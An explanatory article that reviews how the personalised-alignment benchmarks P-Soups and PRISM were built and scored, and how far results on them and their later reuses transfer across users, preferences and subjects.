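# Benchmarks for personalised alignment: what PRISM, P-Soups and their successors measure, and how far results transfer

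## What is personalised alignment, and what must a test of it contain?

Personalised alignment means adapting a large language model's responses to the preferences of the individual user. Alignment in general means making a model behave as people want. Developers usually collect judgements from many raters and train one model on all of them, which then answers everybody in much the same way. But an expert and a beginner who ask about the same concept may want different answers, and Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that even one person's wishes can change with the occasion. They describe ordinary alignment as looking for responses that score well on a reward that depends on the prompt and the response. In personalised alignment, the reward also depends on the user. Whether this helps in practice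 is still disputed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites studies in which personalised methods beat ordinary ones, and another in which the ordinary ones often did as well or better.

Pluralistic alignment is the wider aim of serving a population whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective when asked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation in this third category, where the perspective is a single user's. These aims can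 conflict. A model that always answered from the user's own point of view would be very steerable, but it would leave out most of the reasonable answers that an Overton-pluralistic model should give.

### Training on preferences

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the one that a person preferred. A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance of choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

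P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses those scores for training. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect preference pairs, fit the reward model, and train the language model by trial and error to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that drops the separate reward model and the trial and error. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model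 has the order badly wrong. The trained model can also be used to score responses. A response's score is higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the starting model.

In their standard form, neither method accounts for who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that the learned scores then rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average chance of beating the other candidates. Their example is an imaginary college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which helps the majority a little but harms the poorer students a lot.

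So pooled training does yield an average, but of people's choices, which are a poor record of how strongly they feel. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second type has the same values in reverse. The third slightly prefers medium, valuing it at 1 and the others at 0. Averaged over users, long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 and medium ones only 1. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the other lengths, so DPO ranks it first, although no type strongly favours it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this with the common impression that aligned models feel like "the safe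 average". The blandness may come partly from the arithmetic of the training objective, and only partly from deliberate safety training.

More ratings would not fix this, since both results hold even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues also show that even the average reward across users cannot be inferred from anonymous labels. Knowing which labels came from the same person helps, and they find that a second label from each user is enough for a first correction to DPO. A dataset for personalised alignment therefore has to record which labels came from the same rater.

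### A simple model of one person's preferences

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, offer a formal model that makes the rest of the subject easier to discuss. It starts from a list of preference dimensions, the respects in which responses vary and tastes may differ, such as length or level of expertise. Each response has a rating vector r, with one number per dimension for how much of that quality the response has. The ratings are the same whoever is reading. Each user has a stance vector p, with one number between −1 and 1 per dimension. A positive entry means that the user wants more of the quality, a negative entry means less, and zero means indifference; the size of the number gives the strength of the wish. The user's overall score for a response is the dot product of the two vectors:

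R = p · r = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … (one term for each dimension)

Two invented users, Ruth and Omar, ask how a heat pump works. Their preferences are described on two dimensions, truthfulness and length. Ruth likes a full explanation and has the stance vector (1, 0.5), while Omar wants a brief one and has (1, −0.5). Both care about truth as much as the scale allows. There are three possible responses, with ratings here between 0 and 1.

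| Response | Truthfulness | Length | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Short and accurate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Short and false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Ruth ranks the long accurate response first and Omar ranks the short accurate one first, although the responses and their ratings are the same for both users. Both rank the false response last. Averaging their stance vectors gives (1, 0), so length no longer counts and the short response wins because it is slightly more truthful. Ruth therefore gets the answer she likes less.

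The example helps define two terms that the literature uses rather loosely. A universal value is a dimension on which nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with truthfulness here. A personal value is a dimension on which users want different or opposite things, as with length. A preference pair tests personalisation only when users disagree about which response is better. A model that knows nothing about Ruth or Omar can still correctly predict that both will choose the short accurate response over the short false one.

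Guan and colleagues want universal values, which they name as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to set boundaries within which a system serves personal preferences, rather than to be more terms in the sum. The dot product alone does not enforce such boundaries. Suppose a user with the stance vector (0.2, −1), who values truth a little and brevity much more, has to choose between the long accurate response and the short false one. The first scores −0.74 and the second −0.08, so this user would choose the false one. Someone has to set a rule outside the formula to exclude that choice.

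Whether a dimension of preference counts as universal or personal also depends on how finely one defines it. In an example from the same survey, two users ask about gene editing and both want a helpful answer, but for one of them helpfulness means technical detail, while for the other it means practical implications in plain words.

The model depends on a large assumption, that a person's stances stay the same across contexts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false. The same user might want a professional tone in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual talk, or might generally prefer short responses but want longer ones when they are highly professional. Most studies assume constant stances anyway, because varying ones are hard to implement. Guan and colleagues are less worried about adding the terms linearly, since suitably redefined dimensions can capture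 more complicated patterns. That is mathematically true, but the right dimensions are then hard to find. Much recent work tries to learn them from data. In a set-up that Kang describes as standard, all users share one learned representation of responses, and each user has their own set of weights on it. This is the same dot product with unnamed dimensions.

### The parts of a benchmark

A test of personalised alignment needs six things.

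- Users, who may be real people or simulated ones. A simulated user is a language model told to judge or converse as a described person would.
- A persona for each user, meaning whatever the model under test learns about that person. It can state preferences outright, or leave the model to infer them from past choices, past writing, a profile or demographics.
- Prompts for the model to answer.
- Candidate responses to those prompts, either fixed in advance or written by the systems under test.
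- Labels that record which response each user prefers.
- A scoring rule. One common rule is alignment accuracy, the share of preference pairs that the model orders as the user did. Another is win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one system's response.

Two of the best-known benchmarks, P-Soups and PRISM, supply these components very differently. P-Soups has a language model answer prompts in contrasting styles and uses GPT-4 to simulate feedback. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM links the profiles of 1,500 participants across 75 countries to their own ratings in live conversations. Scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, even when both are called accuracy.

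The choice of candidate responses limits what we can learn from the labels. In the heat-pump example, a user who cares fully about truth will choose the long accurate response if their stance on length is above about 0.14, and the short one if it is below. One label shows which side of that threshold the user is on, but not how far from it. If both responses had been equally long, the label would have carried no information about the user's stance on length. The mix of candidates can also distort a pooled reward. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two user types and three responses in which raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order in which DPO ranks the other two.

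The users must also vary. Kang proves that learning is efficient only if users' weights together cover every direction that could change which response is best for someone. If they do, a simple method's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing for a broad class of methods. If everyone in a dataset had Ruth's stances, a method could learn only one blend from their choices, truthfulness plus half of length, and could never separate the two. Kang's theorems concern a fixed set of users, so a newcomer like Omar, who needs the same ingredients in a different blend, is a harder case.

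### Four kinds of transfer

A model can do well on a benchmark because it has learned to infer people's preferences, or because the test closely resembles its training data. An out-of-distribution test, which uses preferences, people or subjects that were absent from training, helps distinguish between these explanations. Guan and colleagues found that existing benchmarks lacked protocols for checking whether results generalise across users or hold when preferences shift. Generalising can mean at least four things, and success at one does not imply success at another.

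The most modest kind of transfer is to new combinations of known preferences. Training might include users who want short expert answers and users who want long beginner's ones, and the test might then ask for short answers at a beginner's level. Training would have covered each entry in the stance vector, but not the combination. Sorensen and colleagues propose similar benchmarks, which check whether one model can follow many different weightings of the same objectives. They caution that the benchmark should include the kinds of weighting people will want in use.

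Transfer to new dimensions is harder. If no training pair varied in humour, the rating vector has no entry for humour to multiply by a user's stance on it. The model must account for that stance some other way, perhaps by using the word's meaning when a persona mentions it or by drawing on a related dimension such as friendliness.

Transfer to new people means serving someone who contributed nothing to training, usually after seeing a few of their choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a typical design, which splits users into equal groups of seen and unseen people and sets aside some labels from each unseen person for adaptation. After filtering, its PRISM data contain 1,287 users with about six conversations each. Its other dataset, of Reddit post summaries, has only 40 users, each with about 3,750 labelled pairs. Because the training half of PRISM has more than 600 people, many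 unseen users may have tastes similar to those of someone already there. The Reddit training half has only 20 annotators, which is a small sample to learn from.

In a test of transfer to new subjects, the person's preferences are assumed to stay the same while the topic changes. *PersRM-R1* (2025), for instance, tests a personalised reward model on genres absent from its training. The assumption of constant stances matters most here. If a model learns from someone's programming questions that they like short answers, and then does badly on their medical questions, it may have failed to apply the preference to the new subject, or the person may want more detail about their health. Only new labels from that person on the new subject can show which explanation is right.

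## How was P-Soups built, and what does it measure?

The name P-Soups, short for "personalized soups", originally referred to a method but now also covers an evaluation and a dataset. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate language model for each of six preferences, then averaged the models' parameters to serve a user who held several of those preferences at once. (In machine learning, a "soup" is an average of several models.) They evaluated the method on 50 prompts, with a judge comparing the answers of two competing systems. To train the models, they had collected thousands of preference pairs, which later researchers used as a test set.

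A result on P-Soups may refer to either the prompts or the pairs. The 50 prompts have no labelled responses, so any accuracy reported on P-Soups must come from the pairs. *PAD* (2024), which introduced a way to steer a model word by word as it writes, uses only the prompts. Its main comparison scores responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so its 84% win rate on the "P-Soups dataset" doesn't measure how well it follows the preferences that P-Soups is known for. The soup method has a win rate of 81% in the same comparison.

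### Six preferences and eight simulated users

Jang and colleagues chose three preference dimensions and wrote an instruction for each direction. The instructions begin with "Generate" when a model is writing and with "Choose" when a model is judging.

| Dimension | Direction A: a response that is or does this | Direction B: a response that is or does this |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "can be easily understood by an elementary school student" | "only a PhD Student in that specific field could understand" |
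| Informativeness | "concise and to the point, without being verbose" | "very informative, without missing any background information" |
| Style | "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous, like a close friend" | answers "in an unfriendly manner" |

The labels vary between papers. Xie and colleagues, for example, call informativeness "verbosity", and call style "tone" in one place and "friendliness" in another.

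Each simulated user takes one direction from each dimension, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The user AAA wants simple, concise, friendly answers, and BBB wants expert, detailed, unfriendly ones. In the stance-vector model, every entry for these users is 1 or −1, so none of them is indifferent to a dimension or has a mild leaning like Ruth's 0.5 for length.

Some directions also contain more than one preference. Style direction A combines warmth with jokes, so a person who likes warm but serious answers fits neither side. A user who wants all the background in an explanation simple enough for a schoolchild is asking for two things that are hard to achieve together.

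### How the pairs were made

Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chatbots. For each preference, they added the preference to a prompt as an instruction, and an open model called Tulu-30B wrote two responses. GPT-4 then chose the response that followed the instruction better.

GPT-4 applied one preference at a time, so it never had to weigh expertise against length or decide which answer was better overall. If it was told to choose the concise answer about heat pumps, for example, it could correctly pick a short, false one over a long, accurate one, because the instruction did not mention accuracy.

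Both of these responses were attempts at the same thing, and reward models trained only on such pairs performed less well in the reinforcement learning that followed, so the researchers added a neutral response and a negative one. This gave four comparisons per prompt: one positive response over the other, a positive over the neutral, a positive over the negative, and the neutral over the negative. GPT-4 decided only the first. The other three were labelled according to what the model had been told to write, without a human or simulated judge.

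### Averaging models to reach new combinations

The models for the soup all start as copies of Tulu-7B, a smaller relative of the model that wrote the responses. Reinforcement learning turns each copy into a specialist in one preference. To serve the user AAB, the method takes the specialists in simple, concise and unfriendly answers and averages them, parameter by parameter:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

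Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the parameters of the three specialists, and the weights w set how much each specialist contributes. With equal weights, a parameter that has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three models becomes 0.5 in the soup. The result is one model of the original size. The formula doesn't guarantee that this model will behave like a blend of the three, so the researchers had to test whether it did.

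The main method compared with P-Soups was prompted multi-objective training (P-MORL), which trains one model on all eight combinations of preferences. Each training prompt states three preferences, and the reward is the average of the reward model's scores for the response on each one. P-MORL is therefore tested on combinations it was trained on. P-Soups instead merges models that were each trained on a single preference, so its evaluation measures transfer to new combinations of known preferences.

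Merging specialists reduces the number of models to train. With n two-way dimensions, the soup needs 2n specialists, whereas training a separate model for each combination would take 2ⁿ. The difference is small at three dimensions (6 against 8) but large at ten (20 against 1,024).

### Scoring answers to 50 prompts

For the evaluation, Jang and colleagues picked 50 prompts from the test questions of Koala, an academic chatbot project. They looked for prompts that call for open-ended answers, and removed wording that implied a preference, such as a request for an elementary explanation. The prompts include a question about the lung disease sarcoidosis, a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary and a question about whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. With eight users and 50 prompts, there are 400 comparisons between any two systems.

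The judge compares two answers on one dimension at a time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the sign of the sum over the three dimensions decides the comparison. Suppose user AAA asks about the banana, and system X's answer is simpler than system Y's, equally concise and less friendly. The sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a tie. If X's answer were also more concise, the sum would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and X would win even though its answer was less friendly and this user wanted a friendly one. An answer better on all three dimensions would score 3 but still count as one win. The final win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, ignoring ties.

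The score does not measure factual accuracy. In the paper's sample outputs, the expert who wants a concise, unfriendly answer gets the soup's answer that a banana is a fruit, while the expert who wants a full, unfriendly answer gets its answer that a banana is a herbaceous perennial "rather than a fruit". These two users differ only in how much detail they want, which should not change the facts.

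The researchers had already used the 50 prompts to choose which saved version of each trained model to evaluate, so they were not a fresh test either.

### The results in 2023

The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, first with GPT-4 as the judge and then with 24 crowdworkers.

| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, told nothing about the user | 44.04% | 42.36% |
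| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Preference prompting (instructions only, no extra training) | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Multitask fine-tuning (imitating the responses GPT-4 chose) | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| P-Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |

P-Soups ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge, but crowdworkers ranked prompted multi-objective training first. Preference prompting also did worse with people. Its win rate was above 50% when GPT-4 judged and well below 50% when the crowdworkers did.

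The evidence comparing the two leading methods head to head is weak. GPT-4 gave P-Soups 174 wins and 154 losses against prompted training, with 72 ties. Crowdworkers judged 240 comparisons and gave prompted training 86 wins and 67 losses, with 87 ties. If the methods were equally good and each non-tied comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4's would occur about three times in ten, and one at least as uneven as the crowdworkers' about one time in seven. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons reuse the same 50 prompts.

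The paper's human evaluation figures are also inconsistent, as some raw counts in the appendix do not match the main table. Averages recomputed from those counts are 57.5% for multitask fine-tuning, 57.2% for prompted multi-objective training and 54.2% for P-Soups. P-Soups still trails prompted training, but it is no longer clear which method people liked best.

The judges may disagree partly because GPT-4 also labelled the training data, which gives an advantage to any system trained on its labels. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both leading methods learned from those labels. Crowdworkers may also differ from GPT-4 on what counts as friendly or concise. The experiment cannot distinguish either explanation from chance. It does show that GPT-4's rankings of personalised systems need checking against human judgements, even when GPT-4 is told the preference explicitly.

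Some of the soup's success may come from its prompt. In the code repository, *RLPHF* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the soup still receives all three preference instructions as text when it answers. Preference prompting gives the same instructions to the base model, so comparing the two shows how much the specialist training and averaging add. They added a real but small improvement, with the soup winning 55.0% of the decided comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge.

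The personalised methods also did worse than ordinary RLHF when GPT-4 judged which response was better in general, with no preference stated. Ordinary RLHF had been trained to do well on this same judgement by GPT-4. P-Soups, prompted multi-objective training and multitask fine-tuning stayed close to the base model, while preference prompting fell clearly below it.

### Adding sassy and sarcastic

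Jang and colleagues also tested how the approach scales to new preferences. They added two options, sassy and sarcastic, to the style dimension, which raised the number of combinations to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. They retrained the prompted model on all 16, while for the soup they trained two new specialists and kept the old ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soup won 59.06% of decided comparisons.

Each new style had its own specialist model, trained on that style before the test, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to new preferences. Only the combinations were new, as before. The experiment supports the claim that extending the soup takes little extra training, since it needed only two more runs and no retraining on the earlier preferences. A preference nobody had anticipated would still need a new specialist. The result also depends on GPT-4's judgements, and GPT-4 had already favoured the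 soup when the crowdworkers did not.

*PAD* comes closer to testing transfer on the same prompts. It scores a system's answers for expertise, informativeness and creativity, dimensions that the system's training did not define. However, the training data included HelpSteer2, which has ratings for complexity and verbosity, and these are closely related to expertise and informativeness.

### The pairs as a test set

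Most recent accuracies on P-Soups come from tests in which the model has to infer the user's preference from examples, without being told what it is. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,800 of the preference pairs, 300 for each of the six directions. For each test pair, the model is given four other pairs with the same direction, with the chosen and rejected responses marked, and then has to rank the two responses in the test pair.

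So the reused set measures something that the original evaluation did not. In 2023, systems were given the user's preferences and had to write responses to match. In the reused set, the responses already exist, and the difficulty lies in working out the user's preference. Each case also concerns only one preference, whereas each original user held three at once, so the reused set no longer tests the combinations that the soup was designed for.

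Inferring one preference out of six is a fairly narrow task. If the chosen response is the short one in all four examples, a model can do well by picking the short one again, without representing anything else about the person. Success might therefore reflect skill at matching surface features. Some later papers, including *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), report the three dimensions separately, so readers can at least see whether a model with a good average does poorly on one of them.

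The form of the persona also varies. *PersonaVLM* (2026), a paper on long-term personalisation, also uses 1,800 P-Soups cases, 600 per dimension, but describes each as a prompt, a user profile and a pair of responses. A profile may state a preference that four example pairs only imply, so accuracies on P-Soups are comparable only if the models received the same information about the user.

The set's balance is a strength. A model that always preferred the longer answer would tend to be right on the 300 pairs whose user wants full information and wrong on the 300 whose user wants brevity. A fixed preference therefore scores about 50% on each dimension, and a model has to use the persona to do much better. Researchers can also use the opposed directions to reverse a user's choices and check whether the model follows.

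### Disagreement by design

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much P-Soups differs from two other preference datasets. They treated P-Soups as 53,000 samples from six simulated users. One of the other datasets consists of Reddit post summaries labelled by five people, and the other, Personal-LLM, uses eight reward models to simulate users.

| Dataset | Pairs on which any user disagrees | Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | How often a majority vote matches each user |
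|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

These figures limit how much personalisation can help. On P-Soups, a majority vote does little better than chance for any user, and each simulated user is perfectly consistent, so a perfect personalised model could gain more than 40 percentage points over the vote. On the Reddit summaries, the vote is already right at least 81% of the time. Dong and colleagues think people are probably consistent with themselves at most 90% of the time, which would leave at most 9 points to gain.

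In their experiments, personalised reward models gained most over an ordinary one on P-Soups and little on the Reddit summaries. A large gain on P-Soups partly reflects how much disagreement its designers built in, so one should not expect a gain of that size among ordinary users.

The opposed tastes in P-Soups also make the dataset useful for comparing methods. When Dong and colleagues gave a reward model only a user's ID alongside the prompt, it failed to learn those tastes, and more training data did not help. On a dataset where users mostly agree, this failure could have gone unnoticed. *Spectral Souping* (2026), a later paper on combining models, describes a benchmark filtered to keep only examples on which preferences conflict, with 401 of them for testing.

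Dong and colleagues defend such simulated data as a testbed for algorithms, but warn that its perfect consistency may not carry over to real applications. A method could score highly on P-Soups without being able to handle weak preferences, preferences that vary by topic, or people who choose differently when shown the same pair again.

P-Soups also doesn't measure how common each preference is. Its design gives friendly and unfriendly answers equal weight, so half of its eight simulated users want an unfriendly answer, but nobody counted how many people would ask for one.

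## How was PRISM built, and what does it measure?

Unlike P-Soups, PRISM collects feedback from real people and doesn't define their preferences in advance. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people about themselves and how they want AI to behave. Most of them then held live conversations with language models and rated the responses. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted each person's own judgement. PRISM stands for participatory, representative, individualised, subjective and multicultural, the qualities the researchers wanted in the feedback.

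### The people

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Because some countries have far more Prolific workers than others, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 recruitment studies, most for a single country, and capped the number of participants from each.

The UK and the US had larger samples, which Prolific matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers planned for 300 people in each country and ended up with 341 in the UK and 386 in the US, partly because cyberattacks interrupted some sessions and people came back after others had filled their places. Trimming the samples to match the census more closely left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, but the UK sample still had too few over-65s and the US sample had too many white participants.

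PRISM covers a much broader range of people than earlier feedback datasets. In one that Kirk and colleagues use for comparison, 28 people, all living in the US, gave more than 80% of the feedback. But PRISM is a sample of English-speaking crowdworkers. About 65% of participants are white, 48% live in the UK or the US, and 99% of the text is in English. Some regional samples also draw heavily on one country. For example, Israelis make up 94% of the Middle Eastern group.

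### The survey

Each participant first described their background and their experience with language models. They also wrote a short instruction for how an AI should behave in every task, which Kirk and colleagues call a constitution, and a short description of their own values and guiding principles. Either text can later serve as a persona.

Participants then used sliders to rate the importance of various attributes of AI responses. They largely agreed on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Some of their free-text answers directly conflicted. For example, some people wanted an AI that "is human-like", while others wanted one that "doesn't pretend to be human".

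### The conversations

The second stage asked each person to hold six conversations, which went as follows.

1. The participant picked one of three conversation types, with the aim of completing two of each. An unguided conversation could be about anything. A values-guided one concerned something important to the participant, and a controversy-guided one concerned something that people in their community or country disagree about.
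2. The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered it.
3. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people would not anchor later ratings on earlier ones.
4. The highest-rated model carried on the conversation. At each later turn it gave two responses, and the participant rated both.
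5. At the end, the participant rated the chosen model on the attributes from the survey, indicated how much each attribute had influenced the choice, and wrote a comment.

Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 reached this stage. They held 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 responses. Of those ratings, 30,049 come from opening turns, which compare responses from different models. The other 38,322 (56%) come from later turns, where both responses are from the same model. These later responses are more alike, and their scores are closer together.

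The researchers told the models to keep answers to about 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings or tire participants. Most responses ran over, and the average was 89 words.

### Who raises which topics

In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics by similarity of meaning, leaving out about 30% that fitted none. The topics depended strongly on the conversation type. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, values-guided ones about relationships, work or religion, and unguided ones about recipes, travel or popular culture.

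Topic choice was also linked to demographics, though less strongly. After controlling for conversation type, the researchers tested 638 links between demographic groups and topics and found 73 that were significant, when about six would be expected by chance. For instance, women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Yet age, gender, religion and region are poor predictors of what someone will ask, since the statistical models explained only 3% of the variation in topic choice on average, even with conversation type included.

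### How rankings shift with the raters and the subject

The second case study ranked the 21 models. It compared each pair of responses in an opening turn and counted a win for the higher-rated model unless the scores were within five points of each other. The ranking is based on a random walk between models. Each step picks another model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to that model's share of wins against the current one. The models where the walk spends the most time rank highest.

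The models' ranking depended on both the subject and the raters. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Llama-2-7B fell seven places among participants born in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven among those born in Africa. These regional shifts are weak evidence of cultural differences because PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, the ratings barely separated the top ten models.

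Participants' scores partly reflected presentation. In the opening turns, responses scored about 2.7 points higher for each extra 100 characters, so the word limit had not removed the influence of length. Responses with lists scored 7 points higher, and refusals scored 9 points lower. Together, all the features the researchers tested explained about 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could reflect content, the rater's tastes, how each person used the slider, or chance.

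### Who chooses for whom

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group's ratings select a model that everyone else must use. They repeatedly drew a sample of raters, found the model that the sample liked best, and checked how a wider population rated it. They did this separately for the UK and the US. The experiment covers only the choice among 21 existing models, since they did not train any on the samples' feedback.

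Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. All-male samples tended to produce worse results for everyone else. The population average could also hide worse results for some groups. In the US, 100 white raters appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100 did, but worse for people who were not white.

The most popular model for the US sample won only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared. It usually had three rivals, so a model chosen at random would win about 25%. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is plausible, but the 45% figure alone does not measure differences in taste. Participants asked different questions and saw different rivals, so even if everyone had the same preferences, the best model overall could often lose by answering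 a particular question poorly.

### When the prompt stays the same

A better test of taste compares different people's scores for identical text. Participants sometimes happened to type the same prompt and receive an identical response. Kirk and colleagues found 40 such cases, in which the highest and lowest scores for the same response were 35.4 points apart on average. When three people asked "Does God exist?" and a model replied "yes", they scored the reply 71, 17 and 17.

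The researchers also found 44 cases in which one person rated identical responses, usually because two related models produced the same text. The scores in these cases differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. People therefore differ from one another by far more than the errors they make with the slider. But the duplicates mostly appeared side by side, so they do not show whether a person would give the same score a week later.

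A large gap in scores does not prove that two people would choose differently, because a generous scorer and a harsh one can still rank two responses in the same order. Many of the 40 cases are greetings. One reply to "Hello" received scores of 24, 100 and 1, which probably reflects how people use the scale more than their values. The same problem affects a figure in *PEARL* (2026), a paper on updating a system as a user's preferences change. *PEARL* reports that users' average ratings for each of PRISM's 21 models have a standard deviation above 13 points, but those averages depend on how generously people score and what questions they asked, as well as on their taste.

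PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same pair of responses. PRISM's human ratings therefore cannot be used to estimate how much personalisation could gain, an estimate that Dong and colleagues made for P-Soups. A personalised model that scores 60% on PRISM's ratings might be far below the achievable maximum or close to it.

### What people say they want and what they choose

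PRISM participants rated how important each attribute was to them in a survey, then how well their chosen model performed on it and how much it influenced their choice. Researchers can therefore compare what people said in the survey with what they valued in conversation. The performance and influence ratings were strongly correlated, except for safety, but both were only weakly correlated with the importance ratings from the survey.

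Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract. Someone who cares about safety may never have raised a topic where it mattered, or may have found none of the responses safe. Participants may also have enjoyed provoking a model that they would not want to use every day. Another possible cause is that the ratings given after conversations were bunched near the top of the scale, since a narrow range tends to weaken correlations.

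Whatever the cause, a persona built from someone's survey answers may predict their ratings poorly. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the preferences people state from those implicit in their choices. Its method ignores the survey and uses a person's past choices to estimate how much weight they give to attributes such as "concise" or "emotional".

### Turning the ratings into a test

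PRISM was released as a dataset, with no official test split. Nobody labelled its responses for qualities such as expertise or friendliness, so it contains neither the rating vectors nor the stance vectors of the simple model described earlier. To calculate an accuracy, researchers must first decide which people to include, which responses to pair and what information about each person the model being tested may use.

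Suppose a participant gives four opening responses scores of 90, 70, 66 and 20. Pairing every response with every other gives six preference pairs. Dropping near-ties removes the pair scored 70 and 66 and leaves five. Keeping only the best and worst responses leaves one pair, 90 against 20, which is probably the easiest to predict. Across the dataset, the opening turns give about 42,300 pairs and the later turns another 19,161.

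*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) took every pair of responses in a turn and dropped those whose scores differed by less than 10%. It then kept users with at least five pairs, prompts that GPT-4o-mini judged suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This left about a quarter of the possible pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the highest-scored response in each turn with the lowest. It used a subset in which each person held equal numbers of the three conversation types, and reserved half the people as unseen users.

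Kim and colleagues wanted enough data from each participant, which reduced their PRISM experiment to six people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) kept PRISM's profiles and some of its prompts but replaced the human ratings with choices by GPT-4o, which role-played the participants and chose between the two responses in each newly generated, contrasting pair.

| Conversion | People | Pairs | Whose choices |
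|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 723, of whom 378 are for testing | 16,705, after filtering | Participants' |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,246, half of them unseen | Highest against lowest score in each turn | Participants' |
| Kim and colleagues | 6, each with more than 50 pairs | 10 to 40 per person for training | Participants' |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | 1,500 profiles | About 110,000 simulated choices on 2,262 prompts | GPT-4o's |

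All four can yield an accuracy "on PRISM", but these accuracies measure different things. In Ryan and colleagues' test, a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B was right on 54% of pairs when given no information about the user. Adding the user's demographics did not help, but adding selected examples of their past choices raised accuracy to 58%. These scores are low partly by design, since the filter had kept the pairs on which automated judges disagreed. Nobody knows whether other people would have disagreed about the same pairs.

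Kim and colleagues report 70% accuracy for one of their six users, but the 12-point difference doesn't show that their method is better by that much, because their test set was small and had no comparable filter. If a person had 20 pairs left for testing, 70% accuracy would have a standard error of about 10 points. The six users were also unusual in having given so much feedback.

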